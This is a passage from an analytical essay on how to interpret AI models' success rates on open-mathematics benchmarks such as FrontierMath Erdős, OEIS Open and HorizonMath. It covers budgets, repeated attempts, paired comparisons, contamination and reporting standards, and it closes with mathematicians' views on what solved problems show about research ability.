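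The two benchmarks also treat earlier AI successes differently. Bloom chose only from problems that were still open in August, so his set leaves out hard ones that AI had already solved. He estimates that three to five of those were of similar quality. Counting them as successes would raise Astra's rate from 3% to between 7% and 10%, but this is generous because the solutions came from different systems with unknown budgets.

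OEIS Open, however, still includes the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had already solved. Without them, Claude Opus 4.8 would have solved at least 103 of 448, or 23%. Excluding earlier successes from both benchmarks would therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

### What a larger budget adds

Adamczewski recorded how much each model had spent when it solved a conjecture, which shows roughly how it would have done with less money. Success rates rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending:

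success rate at budget B ≈ success rate at $50 + 10 points × log₁₀(B ÷ $50)

If each tenfold increase in budget adds about 10 points to the success rate, raising the budget from $50 to $200 should add about 6 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.6. This pattern appears when about as many conjectures cost between $1 and $10 to solve as cost between $10 and $100. Each tenfold increase then adds about the same number of solutions but costs ten times as much as the one before.

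The additional solutions are therefore much more expensive than the first ones. At $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 left 345 conjectures unsolved. At $200 per attempt, the formula gives about 30 more solutions, but the 315 attempts that still fail would each use another $150. The additional spending would total about $49,000, or roughly $1,600 for each additional solution.

Adamczewski expects the best current models to solve about 216 of the 492 problems with a budget of $200, compared with 147 with a budget of $50. The increase reflects both the larger budget and newer models, so it overstates the effect of the budget alone.

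The success rates hadn't levelled off at $200 per attempt, but the trend can't continue forever. Starting from 44% at $200, it would reach 100% at about $80 million. The trend also only estimates how models behave on smaller budgets, because they are told their limit and may plan around it.

On FrontierMath Erdős, the budget decides whether there is any score at all. Adamczewski and Bloom later ran GPT-6 Astra again on the same problems. It solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and Problem 126 in all four, at costs from $154 to $249. These costs show what it would have scored on average with a lower limit:

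| Budget per attempt | Problem 74 solved | Problem 126 solved | Average score on the 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.2% |
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.5% |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1.7% |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2.9% |

With a $100 limit, Astra would have scored zero about two times out of three, and nobody could have told it apart from the four other models.

### Repeated attempts

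The extra runs were less systematic than the benchmark run. Budgets were often larger, the harness varied, and some problems got more attempts than others. Counting every attempt, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
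| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

The remaining seven problems didn't get repeated complete attempts.

If a model has the same chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Applying this formula to a whole benchmark, with the average success rate as p, gives the wrong answer when some problems are much easier than others.

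Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, so its average success rate is 50%. With p = 0.5, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a 75% chance of solving a problem within two attempts and a 99.9% chance within ten, but the model solves only half of the problems however often it tries.

The Astra results are close to this extreme. The table below covers the 61 problems with repeated attempts. The first column of results uses each problem's observed success rate, such as 1/2 for Problem 1 and 0 for the 56 unsolved problems. The second uses the average of those 61 rates, 5.2%, for every problem.

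| Attempts per problem | Expected solutions, own rate for each problem | Expected solutions, one average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.2 |

Astra solved five of the problems, with an average of about three attempts at each. A prediction based on the average rate would have been nine. By ten attempts per problem, a prediction made this way is five times too high.

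Using the benchmark's rate of 2.9% instead gives about six solutions in 68 problems after three attempts. This matches the observed result only by coincidence, because the benchmark's limit was $300 and many of the extra attempts had a higher limit. If every attempt had a 2.9% chance of success, it would also be almost impossible for all ten attempts at Problems 74 and 126 to succeed.

Each failed attempt also makes it more likely that a problem is one of the hard ones. With the rates in the table, the average chance of success is 5.2% on the first attempt, but only about 0.5% on the fourth if the first three failed.

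Some of the 56 unsolved problems may have a small chance of being solved on each attempt. With 0 successes in 172 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 2.1%. The upper end could be somewhat too low, because these problems were grouped together after every attempt at them had failed. At 2.1%, trying each problem once more would produce about one new solution.

Larger budgets seem to have mattered more than repetition. All the successes on Problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the extra runs found no new solutions within the original limit. A larger budget didn't guarantee success, since two of the three attempts at each of Problems 548 and 571 failed.

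Different models also mostly solved the same conjectures. On the full OEIS set at $50, the three models solved 30%, 26% and 22%. If their successes had been independent, together they would have solved about 60% of the conjectures, or 293. But all of Adamczewski's experiments combined, including the $200 runs on the subset, solved only 160.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a similar limit on an older benchmark whose answers are known. In 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%. Adding every run of every other available model raised the share to 57%.

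A limit of this kind applies to the models tested and can change when a better model appears. The 17 Erdős problems solved by 29 October include at least 12 that Astra hadn't solved in these runs. Astra had made repeated attempts at all but seven of its unsolved problems, so at least five of the 12 are among the 56 it had repeatedly failed to solve.

### The cost of a solution

The average cost of a successful attempt understates the cost per solution because it leaves out failed attempts. On OEIS Open, successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 cost $10 on average. If each of its 345 failed attempts used the full $50, the run cost about $18,700, or $127 for each of the 147 solutions.

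| Runs | Problems solved | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per solution, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 | $10 | about $130 |
| OEIS Open, GPT-5.5 | about 128 of 492 | $6 | about $150 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run | 2 of 68 | $233 | about $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 5 of 68 | $326 | over $44,000 |

GPT-5.5 probably cost more per solution than Claude Opus 4.8 because it failed more often, although it cost less if you count only the successful attempts.

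The benchmark run's $10,000 per solution is also uncertain, because it depends on a success rate based on two solutions. At $300 per attempt, the confidence interval of 0.4% to 10% puts the cost per solution between about $3,000 and $80,000.

That figure also assumes that every failed attempt stopped at $300. Because of the pricing mistake, the run must have cost about $37,000. The run also produced the disproof of Problem 1, so it actually cost about $12,000 for each of three solutions.

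All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom put the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, so the extra attempts cost about $200,000. They added three solutions to the official two, at around $67,000 per added solution. Using the benchmark run's actual cost instead, and crediting that run with solving Problem 1, leaves about $183,000 for two new solutions, or over $90,000 each.

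Only about $4,600 of the $220,000, or 2%, went to successful attempts. Nine of the 14 successes repeated a result Astra had already found. Repeats don't add to the number of problems solved, but they can be useful. For example, Astra's four proofs for Problem 126 seem to include three different arguments.

Someone who only wanted new solutions could have saved at most about $3,000, a small part of the total, by dropping each problem once Astra had solved it and so avoiding the nine repeats. Nearly all the money was spent on problems that Astra never solved, and nobody knew in advance which ones those were.

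## How to compare rates across models and over time

GPT-6 Astra solved 2.9% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős (in a pre-release version), about 14% in OpenProblemBench and 70% in First Proof's third round. Each test had different problems, limits and ways of checking answers, so a model that scored 14% on another list would not necessarily be as capable as Astra.

A single company's published rates can vary just as much. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an internal model, that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. A Yicai news story, *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), describes a chart in which this model solved up to 48% of a selected set of open problems, about three times Astra's best. Four weeks later, OpenAI said the same model had produced its October release, which contained 372 sets of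 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. This fivefold difference doesn't reflect a decline in the model's ability. The three-to-one ratio is more informative than either percentage because it compares two models on the same problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to prove the announced results.

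### Pairing results by problem

A sound comparison gives both models the same problems, budget, harness and checker, and counts every attempt. It also records which problems each model solved, so that the results can be paired by problem. Problems that both models solved, or that neither solved, don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each problem that only one of them solved is equally likely to have been solved by either.

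Suppose model A solves 43 of 100 problems and model B solves 37. The strength of the evidence depends on how much their solutions overlap:

| Solved by both | Only by A | Only by B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 35 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 23 | 17 | 0.43 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they claim a difference. Someone who knew only the totals, 43 and 37, would have to use a test for separate groups, which gives about 0.47 whatever the overlap. Publishing the result for each problem takes almost no effort and can turn weak evidence into fairly strong evidence.

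Pairing also reduces the error caused by faulty problems. If both models exploit a loophole in a conjecture, both success rates rise, but the result of the paired test doesn't change.

### Two of 68 against none

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. The confidence intervals for their success rates overlap heavily (0.4% to 10% for Astra and 0% to 5% for Sol), and a direct test also gives only weak evidence that the rates differ.

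Astra succeeded in 2 of 68 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none of 68. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for small counts, takes the total of two successes as given. If the models were equally good, the chance that Astra got the first success would be 68 in 136, and the chance that it also got the second would be 67 in 135, which multiply to about 0.25. Two successes for GPT-5.6 Sol would be just as lopsided, so the p-value is about 0.5. Pairing the attempts by problem doesn't help, because both successes would go to the same model half of the time by chance.

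Astra would have needed to solve six of the 68 problems for a comparison with a model that solved none to give a p-value below 0.05. A model with a true success rate of 2.9% would have to attempt about 200 such problems to have a roughly even chance of solving at least six, which would cost up to $60,000. Bloom's list may not contain 200 open problems of that standard.

Three other models also scored zero, which slightly strengthens the evidence that Astra is better. Comparing Astra's 2 in 68 with 0 in 272 for the other four models combined gives a p-value of 0.04. But Astra was singled out after the results were known, and 0.04 is valid only for someone who predicted beforehand that the newest model would come first. If all five models were equally capable, whichever had the first success would have a 20% chance of getting the second as well.

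Astra's total of five solved problems across all its attempts isn't comparable with the other models' results, because Astra had repeated attempts, often with larger budgets, while the other models had one $300 attempt per problem. Using that total would give a misleadingly low p-value of 0.06 (5 of 68 against 0 of 68) instead of 0.5.

### What repeated runs add

The extra attempts also help show whether a success was luck. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts and Problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300.

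We can leave out the benchmark run to avoid counting the two successes that drew attention to these problems. Astra then has five successes on Problem 74, and GPT-5.6 Sol has one failure. If both models were equally good at the problem, the probability that the one failure among the six attempts would be GPT-5.6 Sol's is 1/6. For Problem 126, where Astra has three successes outside the benchmark run, the probability is 1/4. The probability of both is 1/24, or about 4%, compared with 25% for the same one-sided calculation on the benchmark run alone. The 4% is only a rough figure because the extra runs had varying harnesses and budgets, and it applies to these two problems, not to Erdős problems in general.

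Little is known about the other models' chances on the two problems. A model with a 50% chance of solving each would fail both on a single try a quarter of the time. On Epoch AI's older benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, the first model to solve one problem was not the only one that could. Barreto and Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had failed to solve in several attempts since. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's harness.

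Giving the four other models as many attempts as Astra had at Problems 74 and 126 would take 32 more runs and cost at most $9,600. If one of them failed all six attempts at Problem 74, the 95% interval for its chance of success would run from 0% to 46%. Astra's interval, from six successes in six attempts, is 54% to 100%, so the two intervals would no longer overlap.

This inexpensive test would still be biased towards Astra, because it retries only problems Astra can solve. Another model might occasionally solve one that Astra can't. Checking this would require running all four models on all 68 problems again, which would cost about $82,000 for each extra round.

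### When solved problems leave the list

Lists of open problems change as people solve the problems on them. Bloom's website had about 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025 and 652 in August 2026. A better model tested on the later list can have a lower success rate if the easier problems have already been solved.

When editors remove solved problems from a list, a better model tested later can have a lower success rate. For example, a list might have 600 open problems, of which 60 are within reach of current models. Model A solves half of those 60, so its success rate is 30 of 600, or 5%. The editors then remove the 30 solved problems. Later a better model, B, solves 80% of the 30 reachable problems that are left, but its success rate is 24 of 570, or 4.2%.

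| | Original 600 problems | Remaining 570 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 (5.0%) | 0 to 15 (0% to 2.6%) |
| Model B | 48 (8.0%) | 24 (4.2%) |

Model B is ahead in both columns. It looks worse only in a comparison of A's rate on the original list with B's rate on the remaining problems. The drop could be larger in practice, because A would probably have solved the easiest problems first and left the harder ones for B.

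A's score on the remaining problems depends on why it missed 30 of the reachable ones. If it has a 50% chance on each, a fresh attempt would solve about 15. If it can solve only the 30 it has already solved, it would solve none. Astra's repeated runs, in which most of the successes came from the same two problems, suggest the number would be closer to zero. The remaining problems favour B because the editors kept those that A had failed to solve.

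The original list can also favour B. If A's 30 solutions are in B's training data, B might reproduce all of them and score 54 of 600, or 9%. Reporting both columns gives readers some idea of the possible error. Doing so requires a frozen copy of the original list and a second run of the old model. At $300 per attempt, that run could cost $171,000 for the 570 problems.

### Training data, prices and harnesses

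Contamination hasn't yet affected FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Its web page lists June 2026 as the latest published training cutoff among models tested by the end of October, and all 17 solutions came after that. For later models, evaluators can exclude the solved problems.

If all 17 were removed, 51 problems would remain, and all five models would tie at 0 of 51 because both of Astra's official successes are among the 17. The filter would stop newer models from scoring with memorised proofs, but it would also erase the only difference between models that the benchmark has measured so far. Epoch AI points out that failures would still be informative. If a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one solved, it is presumably weaker, although a single failure could also be bad luck.

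First Proof avoids contamination by using new unpublished problems in each round. It reports that between the second and third rounds, ProofCouncil rose from 7 to 9 correct answers out of 10, and OpenAI's model rose from 5 to 7. OpenAI's entry had changed from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, and its cost for all ten problems had fallen from $117 to $36. But the problems and the scoring had also changed, and even under identical conditions, a rise from 5 to 7 out of 10 has a p-value of about 0.65. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro again on the new problems would have provided a common baseline for the two rounds. The computing would probably have been cheap, but the referees would have had to grade ten more proofs.

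When prices fall, the same dollar limit buys more computation. On OEIS Open, each tenfold increase in spending added about 10 percentage points to the success rate, so halving a model's price would add about 3 points (10 × log₁₀ 2) without any change in the model. That is most of the 4-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the full set.

The harness can also use the wrong prices. GPT-6 Astra's real prices were about twice the metered ones, so Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost from the token counts. They needed a count for each token type, not just the total, because the ratio between real and metered cost varied from 1.8 to 2.0 with the mix of types. Recalculating takes little work, but it can't undo any effect that the wrong meter had on how the model paced its work.

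Price changes would not affect a limit set in tokens, but a token from a small model is much cheaper than one from a large model. Dollars suit a buyer who wants to know what a solution costs today, while tokens are better for tracking one model over time. Publishing both figures lets readers use whichever they need.

Harnesses and settings change as well. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on HorizonMath twice. It solved 10 of 113 problems in OpenAI's Codex harness at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, and 13 in a different harness at the "Max" setting. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 8, so the apparent gain from one model to the next is either two problems or five, depending on the run. The checker also rejected 50 answers from the Codex run for using forbidden methods, and 16 from the Max run. Because the harness and the setting both differed, it is impossible to say which caused the gap.

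Evaluators can keep using an old harness for every new model, but the results may understate what a model could do with better tools. Or they can switch to a new harness and run one older model in both, which shows how much of the change in success rate comes from the harness. This requires one extra run and works only while the company still offers the older model.

### HorizonMath since March

HorizonMath has the longest published series of results on roughly the same set of problems, but the set grew from 101 problems in March 2026 to 113 in later versions. Wang and colleagues include ten solved problems for calibration, so the number of open problems rose from 91 to 103.

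| Version | Model | Calibration problems solved | Open problems solved | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 of 10 | 2 of 91 | 7% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 each | 0 of 91 each | 3% each |
| Latest | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 of 10 | 3 of 103 | 7% |
| Latest | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 of 10 | 4 of 103 | 9% |
| Latest | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 of 10 | 6 of 103 | 12% |

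The overall rates mix open problems with solved ones. GPT-5.6 Sol Max's success rate on open problems is 5.8%, about half of its overall rate.

GPT-5.4 Pro's count of successes also rose between versions. The project's web page, *HorizonMath*, lists two new results for it in March. A later version of the paper, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, covers 113 problems and lists three. The model's name hadn't changed, so someone who compared its March count with a newer model's latest count would wrongly attribute part of the difference to the newer model.

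The latest version allows a paired comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved the three open problems that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved and three more, and specialists have verified all six solutions. The models differed on only those three additional problems, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Adding the calibration problems lowers it to between 0.06 and 0.23, depending on how many of them both models solved. Wang and colleagues don't report that number.

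Contamination may partly explain the three shared successes. Wang and colleagues publicly described two of GPT-5.4 Pro's results in March, so a newer model could have learned them, even though the team calls HorizonMath immune to contamination because nobody knows the solutions. Contamination is a less likely explanation for the three extra solutions. One is an exact formula for an integral of the fifth power of the Airy function, a standard function in physics. Wang and colleagues had used this problem in March as an example of an unsolved one. The other two concern spherical electromagnetic waves.

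Wang and colleagues had rated the problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved as probably within reach of known techniques, and these three as needing a significant advance in method. The ratings are subjective, but they suggest that the newer model solved harder problems as well as more of them.

Among the freely downloadable models, Kimi K2.6 solved one calibration problem and its successor, Kimi K3, solved three, but neither solved any open problems. The trend on open problems is therefore based on two OpenAI models and three additional solutions.

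### The log of FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems has a longer record of solutions, but its list and rules have changed repeatedly. The change log that Epoch AI keeps includes these entries for 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Added two problems |
| 5 March | Removed a problem, which had an AI-generated solution, because no solution would be publishable on its own |
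| 27 June | Stopped displaying failed AI attempts |
| 31 July | Expanded the list to 50 problems and removed three |
| 12 August | Provisionally marked a problem about a Hadamard matrix as solved by AI |
| 16 September | Introduced the "human + AI" label, applied it to earlier solutions and removed a problem |

The Hadamard problem was to fill a 668 × 668 grid with the numbers 1 and −1 so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Solving it was clear progress, since nobody had found such a grid before. But we can't tell from the log how the success rate changed, because the number of problems grew and the number of attempts is unknown. Anyone who now counts AI solutions must also decide whether to include the "human + AI" ones, as Epoch AI suggests. A graph that included them from 16 September on, but kept the old labels before then, would show a jump on that date even though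 no model had solved anything that day.

Companies also don't compete on equal terms. So far, only OpenAI has bought access to the programs that check the answers, so it can test as many candidate solutions as it likes before announcing one.

When a problem list is revised, its maintainers should number each version and keep removed problems in an archive with their results. Comparisons between models tested on different versions should use only the problems that appear in both. This costs little, but the versions may have few problems in common. Only a minority of the roughly 50 problems now in Epoch AI's benchmark were there in March.

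### What trend the evidence supports

Comparisons on other problem sets point the same way as HorizonMath. In each row below, an older and a newer OpenAI model tried the same problems:

| Problem set | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath, open problems | GPT-5.4 Pro: 3 of 103 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max: 6 of 103 |
| OEIS Open, $200 subset | GPT-5.5: at most 41 of 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 43 of 100 |
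| OpenProblemBench, four judges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5 to 7 of 82 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 to 15 of 82 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 of 68 | GPT-6 Astra: 2 of 68 |
| OpenAI's selected problems | GPT-6 Astra: about 16% | Internal model: up to 48% |

The newer model did better in all five comparisons. If newer and older models were equally good, either the newer or the older ones would do better in all five only about 6% of the time. The rows share some models, so they aren't fully independent, and OpenAI chose the problems in the last row. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain without real improvement from one model to the next.

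The size of the improvement is much less certain. The newer model solved slightly more problems on OEIS Open, about twice as many on HorizonMath and OpenProblemBench, and three times as many on OpenAI's own selection. Multiplying these ratios would not give a valid figure for progress during 2026, because each ratio depends on how many problems were slightly too hard for the older model. The same two models would score almost the same on a list of mostly very easy and very hard problems.

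### What a report has to state

A week before OpenAI's October release, the advisory group that OpenAI consulted about it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 mathematicians and others replied to the group's survey. The group asks companies to name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When companies release many results at once, the group also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

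The group would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. This lack of access also limits comparisons, because nobody outside OpenAI can run its internal model on a second list of problems or repeat its attempts.

Those recommendations would supply a denominator for each release. Comparing two rates takes more detail. Epoch AI reported Astra's 3% as a result "in this scaffold, at this budget", and a complete report would state:

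- the full list of problems, its version and date, and how someone chose them
- the exact model, its reasoning setting and its training cutoff
- the harness version, the tools, and any access to the web or to papers
- the limit on each attempt in dollars, tokens and hours, with the date of the prices
- the number of attempts at each problem, and the total cost with failures included
- the prompts and any human help during the attempts
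- who or what checked the answers, and what counted as solved
- the result of every attempt at every problem, including any that the evaluators later removed

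## What a solved problem shows about research ability

If a complete report showed that a model solved 10% of the 652 open Erdős problems listed on Bloom's website in August 2026, the model would have solved about 65. Bloom's selection for FrontierMath Erdős also covers 65 numbered problems (in 68 entries, because one problem appears three times and another twice). The model's 10% could therefore include all the problems that Bloom considers hardest and most interesting, or none of them.

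Mathematicians would react very differently to these two results, but the success rate is the same. The rate doesn't measure how hard people had tried to solve each problem, how much the answer matters, how new the argument is, or whether anyone has understood it.

### Effort and importance

Bloom has criticised using his whole list to measure AI progress, because its problems are so unequal. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until the website made them popular. A problem's age is therefore weak evidence of its difficulty.

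Failed attempts are better evidence of difficulty. If a typical specialist had a 50% chance of solving a problem, it would remain unsolved after ten independent attempts only about once in a thousand cases (0.5^10). There is such evidence for Problems 90, 146 and 183, on which specialists had published many partial results but no full solution. Adamczewski and Bloom call AI's success on these three "a watershed moment" in its ability to do meaningful mathematical research.

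Effort and importance usually go together, because mathematicians work on what they care about. The Jacobian conjecture is a partial exception. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it had been open since 1939, but the case that experts care about most is still unsolved. Some of the physicists who replied to Malinowski complained that an answer was correct but uninteresting.

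One sign of a solution's importance is what other people do with it. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks, and that within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used such techniques on the sum-product conjecture. The conjecture is that if you form all the sums and all the products of pairs from a large set of numbers, at least one of these two collections must be almost as large as the square of the set's size. They found sets of real numbers for which both collections are smaller than that. The version for whole numbers is still open. A success rate counts the unit distance problem as one solved problem and doesn't include this later work.

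### New arguments and understood arguments

Readers can learn little about the arguments from a count of solved problems, as two of GPT-6 Astra's solutions show. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about trees, which are connected networks without loops. It states that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 connections must contain every tree on k points, provided n is at least k. For k = 3, the conjecture is easy to see because the only tree is a path of two connections, and if there are more than n/2 connections, two must share a point.

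Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and could easily show that twice as many connections would be enough. Astra proved the full conjecture by counting. It considered every possible order of the n points and, for each order, counted the points connected to the first point. If the network has m connections, the total over all orders is 2m(n − 1)!. Astra proved by induction that this total is at most (k − 2)n! if the network is missing some tree on k points. Dividing both by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so a network with more than (k − 2)n/2 connections contains every tree on k points.

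Bloom and Adamczewski call this proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Bloom considers the proof of Problem 571 the most difficult of the five. That problem concerns how many connections a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. Specialists will need some time to work out how the proof relates to the substantial earlier work on the problem. The two solutions count equally in Astra's total, though the first is a simple idea that everyone had missed and nobody yet knows how new the second is.

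Reading a proof can also reveal more than the checker confirmed. Problem 74 concerns networks in which any n points can be coloured with two colours, so that connected points differ, after deleting at most f(n) of the connections between them. The Lean proof shows that three colours suffice for the whole network if f grows slowly enough, but it doesn't specify how slowly. The argument itself appears to work when f(n) is about log n ÷ log log n, which is much more informative. For Problem 1, Astra's argument used a sequence of matrices, but Bloom found it more natural to think in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He has put informal explanations of all five solutions on his website, as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

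### Epoch AI's significance grades

FrontierMath: Open Problems grades each problem by how notable a solution would be. The highest grade is for potential breakthroughs, such as the knot problem that Epoch AI dropped because its verifier was unreliable. Even at the lowest grade, a solution must be publishable as a result in its own right.

Epoch AI has removed two problems for falling below its minimum standard. The first, removed in March 2026, already had an AI-generated solution. The second, removed in July, was the conjecture by Brian and Larson that Barreto and Price had settled with GPT-5.4 Pro. It concerned hypergraphs, networks whose connections can join more than two points. Epoch AI decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. Brian and Larson had tried and failed to solve it several times, so experts can struggle with a problem that doesn't matter much to anyone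 else.

Epoch AI may well be right about both problems, but regrading problems after they are solved is risky. Solved problems tend to look easier than open ones, and people have more reason to re-examine them. Suppose AI solves 3 of 50 problems, or 6%, and the organisers then remove two of the three as too minor. The score drops to 1 of 48, or 2%, while equally minor unsolved problems stay on the list.

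Grading every problem in advance avoids this, and Bloom tried to do so for the Erdős benchmark. He admits that his choices are subjective. According to Epoch AI, when he helped select problems for its other benchmark, he expected every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling and others obviously right. Publishing a separate count for each grade also helps, because a single weighted score would depend on how many minor results someone thinks a breakthrough is worth.

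### Why a few per cent can be a lot

A mathematician who seriously attempts five open problems a year and solves 2% of them will solve one per decade. A model can attempt thousands at once. If it solved 2% of the 14,865 problems in ConjectureBench, it would solve almost 300.

In an interview on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* podcast, Daniel Litt said he expected AI to matter because the marginal cost of trying something was becoming very small. His slides for a 2026 talk, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, list a "vast increase in available semi-expert attention" and "last-mile" results among the ways language models are changing mathematics, with Erdős problems as the example of both. Semi-expert attention is most valuable on problems experts have not looked at, such as many of the forgotten questions on Bloom's list.

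AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows that being able to work in many areas is useful in research. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would take one person almost six years, and few people are experts in all of those areas.

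Solving easy problems also makes the hard ones easier to see. When Bloom started his website, he hoped that modern methods would clear away many of the obscure questions and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones. A model that solves only neglected problems helps with this. Where problems are important, even a low success rate can be affordable. Adamczewski and Bloom think that about $10,000 per solution may be a modest price for one of the 68.

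These figures cover only producing proofs. Someone still has to find out which of the 300 solutions are worth knowing about and explain those.

### After the proof

Terence Tao's essay for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians describes the work that follows a proposed solution. Tao starts with the simple goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without helping mathematics. Many purported solutions are wrong, so people must verify them. A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so someone must explain it. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept the result. Finally, the best results must enter textbooks, restated in their natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

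The number of solved problems used to be a fair guide to progress on all these stages, because someone who solved a hard problem had usually developed a technique, could teach it and often attracted students to the subject. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects AI to cause this problem because generative models are unusually good at producing output that looks satisfactory but isn't, and because AI companies have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to quote.

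A person who proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture would almost certainly know its history and be able to give a good lecture on it. An identical proof from a model is much weaker evidence that the model could do the same.

The later stages can also limit how much a higher success rate achieves. Suppose a model produces 200 correct proofs a month, and specialists can properly explain 20. After a year, 240 proofs have been explained and 2,160 are waiting. If the success rate doubles, 4,560 are waiting, but the number explained is still 240. Tao calls the result "proof indigestion". He reports that sites such as Bloom's already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that a substantial number of them still lack an expert willing to check and vouch for the argument.

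Better AI writing would help, but Tao thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned to think like the mathematician Jean Bourgain by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers. As a rule of thumb, he thinks a result shouldn't be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

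*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) offers some support for Tao's concern. It compares public accounts of AI research on 11 long-standing problems with the human literature on the same problems. The AI accounts focus on closing problems and recombining ideas, while the human papers include more discussion of procedures, limits and further questions. But these are finished texts, and a company announcing a solution has little reason to list dead ends, so the difference doesn't show that a model couldn't describe them if asked.

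Those who think low rates matter can also reply that AI helps with digestion. Wouter van Doorn, an active contributor to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that he takes ideas from language models, then simplifies and generalises them into proofs that are easier to read. Even Tao used AI to prepare a "digestion" of an AI-generated result, according to the essay *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), which criticises him for it. If AI speeds up explanation as much as it speeds up proof, the backlog needn't grow. Tao expects AI exposition to improve, but he doesn't think authors or their tools can secure other mathematicians' acceptance, which takes time and human judgement.

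The critical essay's more radical objection is that mathematicians value the act of solving problems more than the solutions. Hard problems are useful partly because they motivate research, and a quick answer from AI removes the motive. There is some evidence of this effect. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because there is no point once AI can. The objection is a reason to care about how people use AI, but it isn't evidence that models lack research ability, since it would be even stronger if they solved every problem.

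### Finding the question

Every success rate in mathematics is measured on questions that someone else wrote. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems. They quote Litt, who often finds it much harder to formulate the key lemmas than to prove them. Litt sees research mainly as a search for "the most basic situation in which our understanding fails", with solving problems second.

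The unit distance result impressed him but hasn't changed his mind. In a later interview with the investment firm a16z, he argued that models can carry out long calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but are still weak at intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

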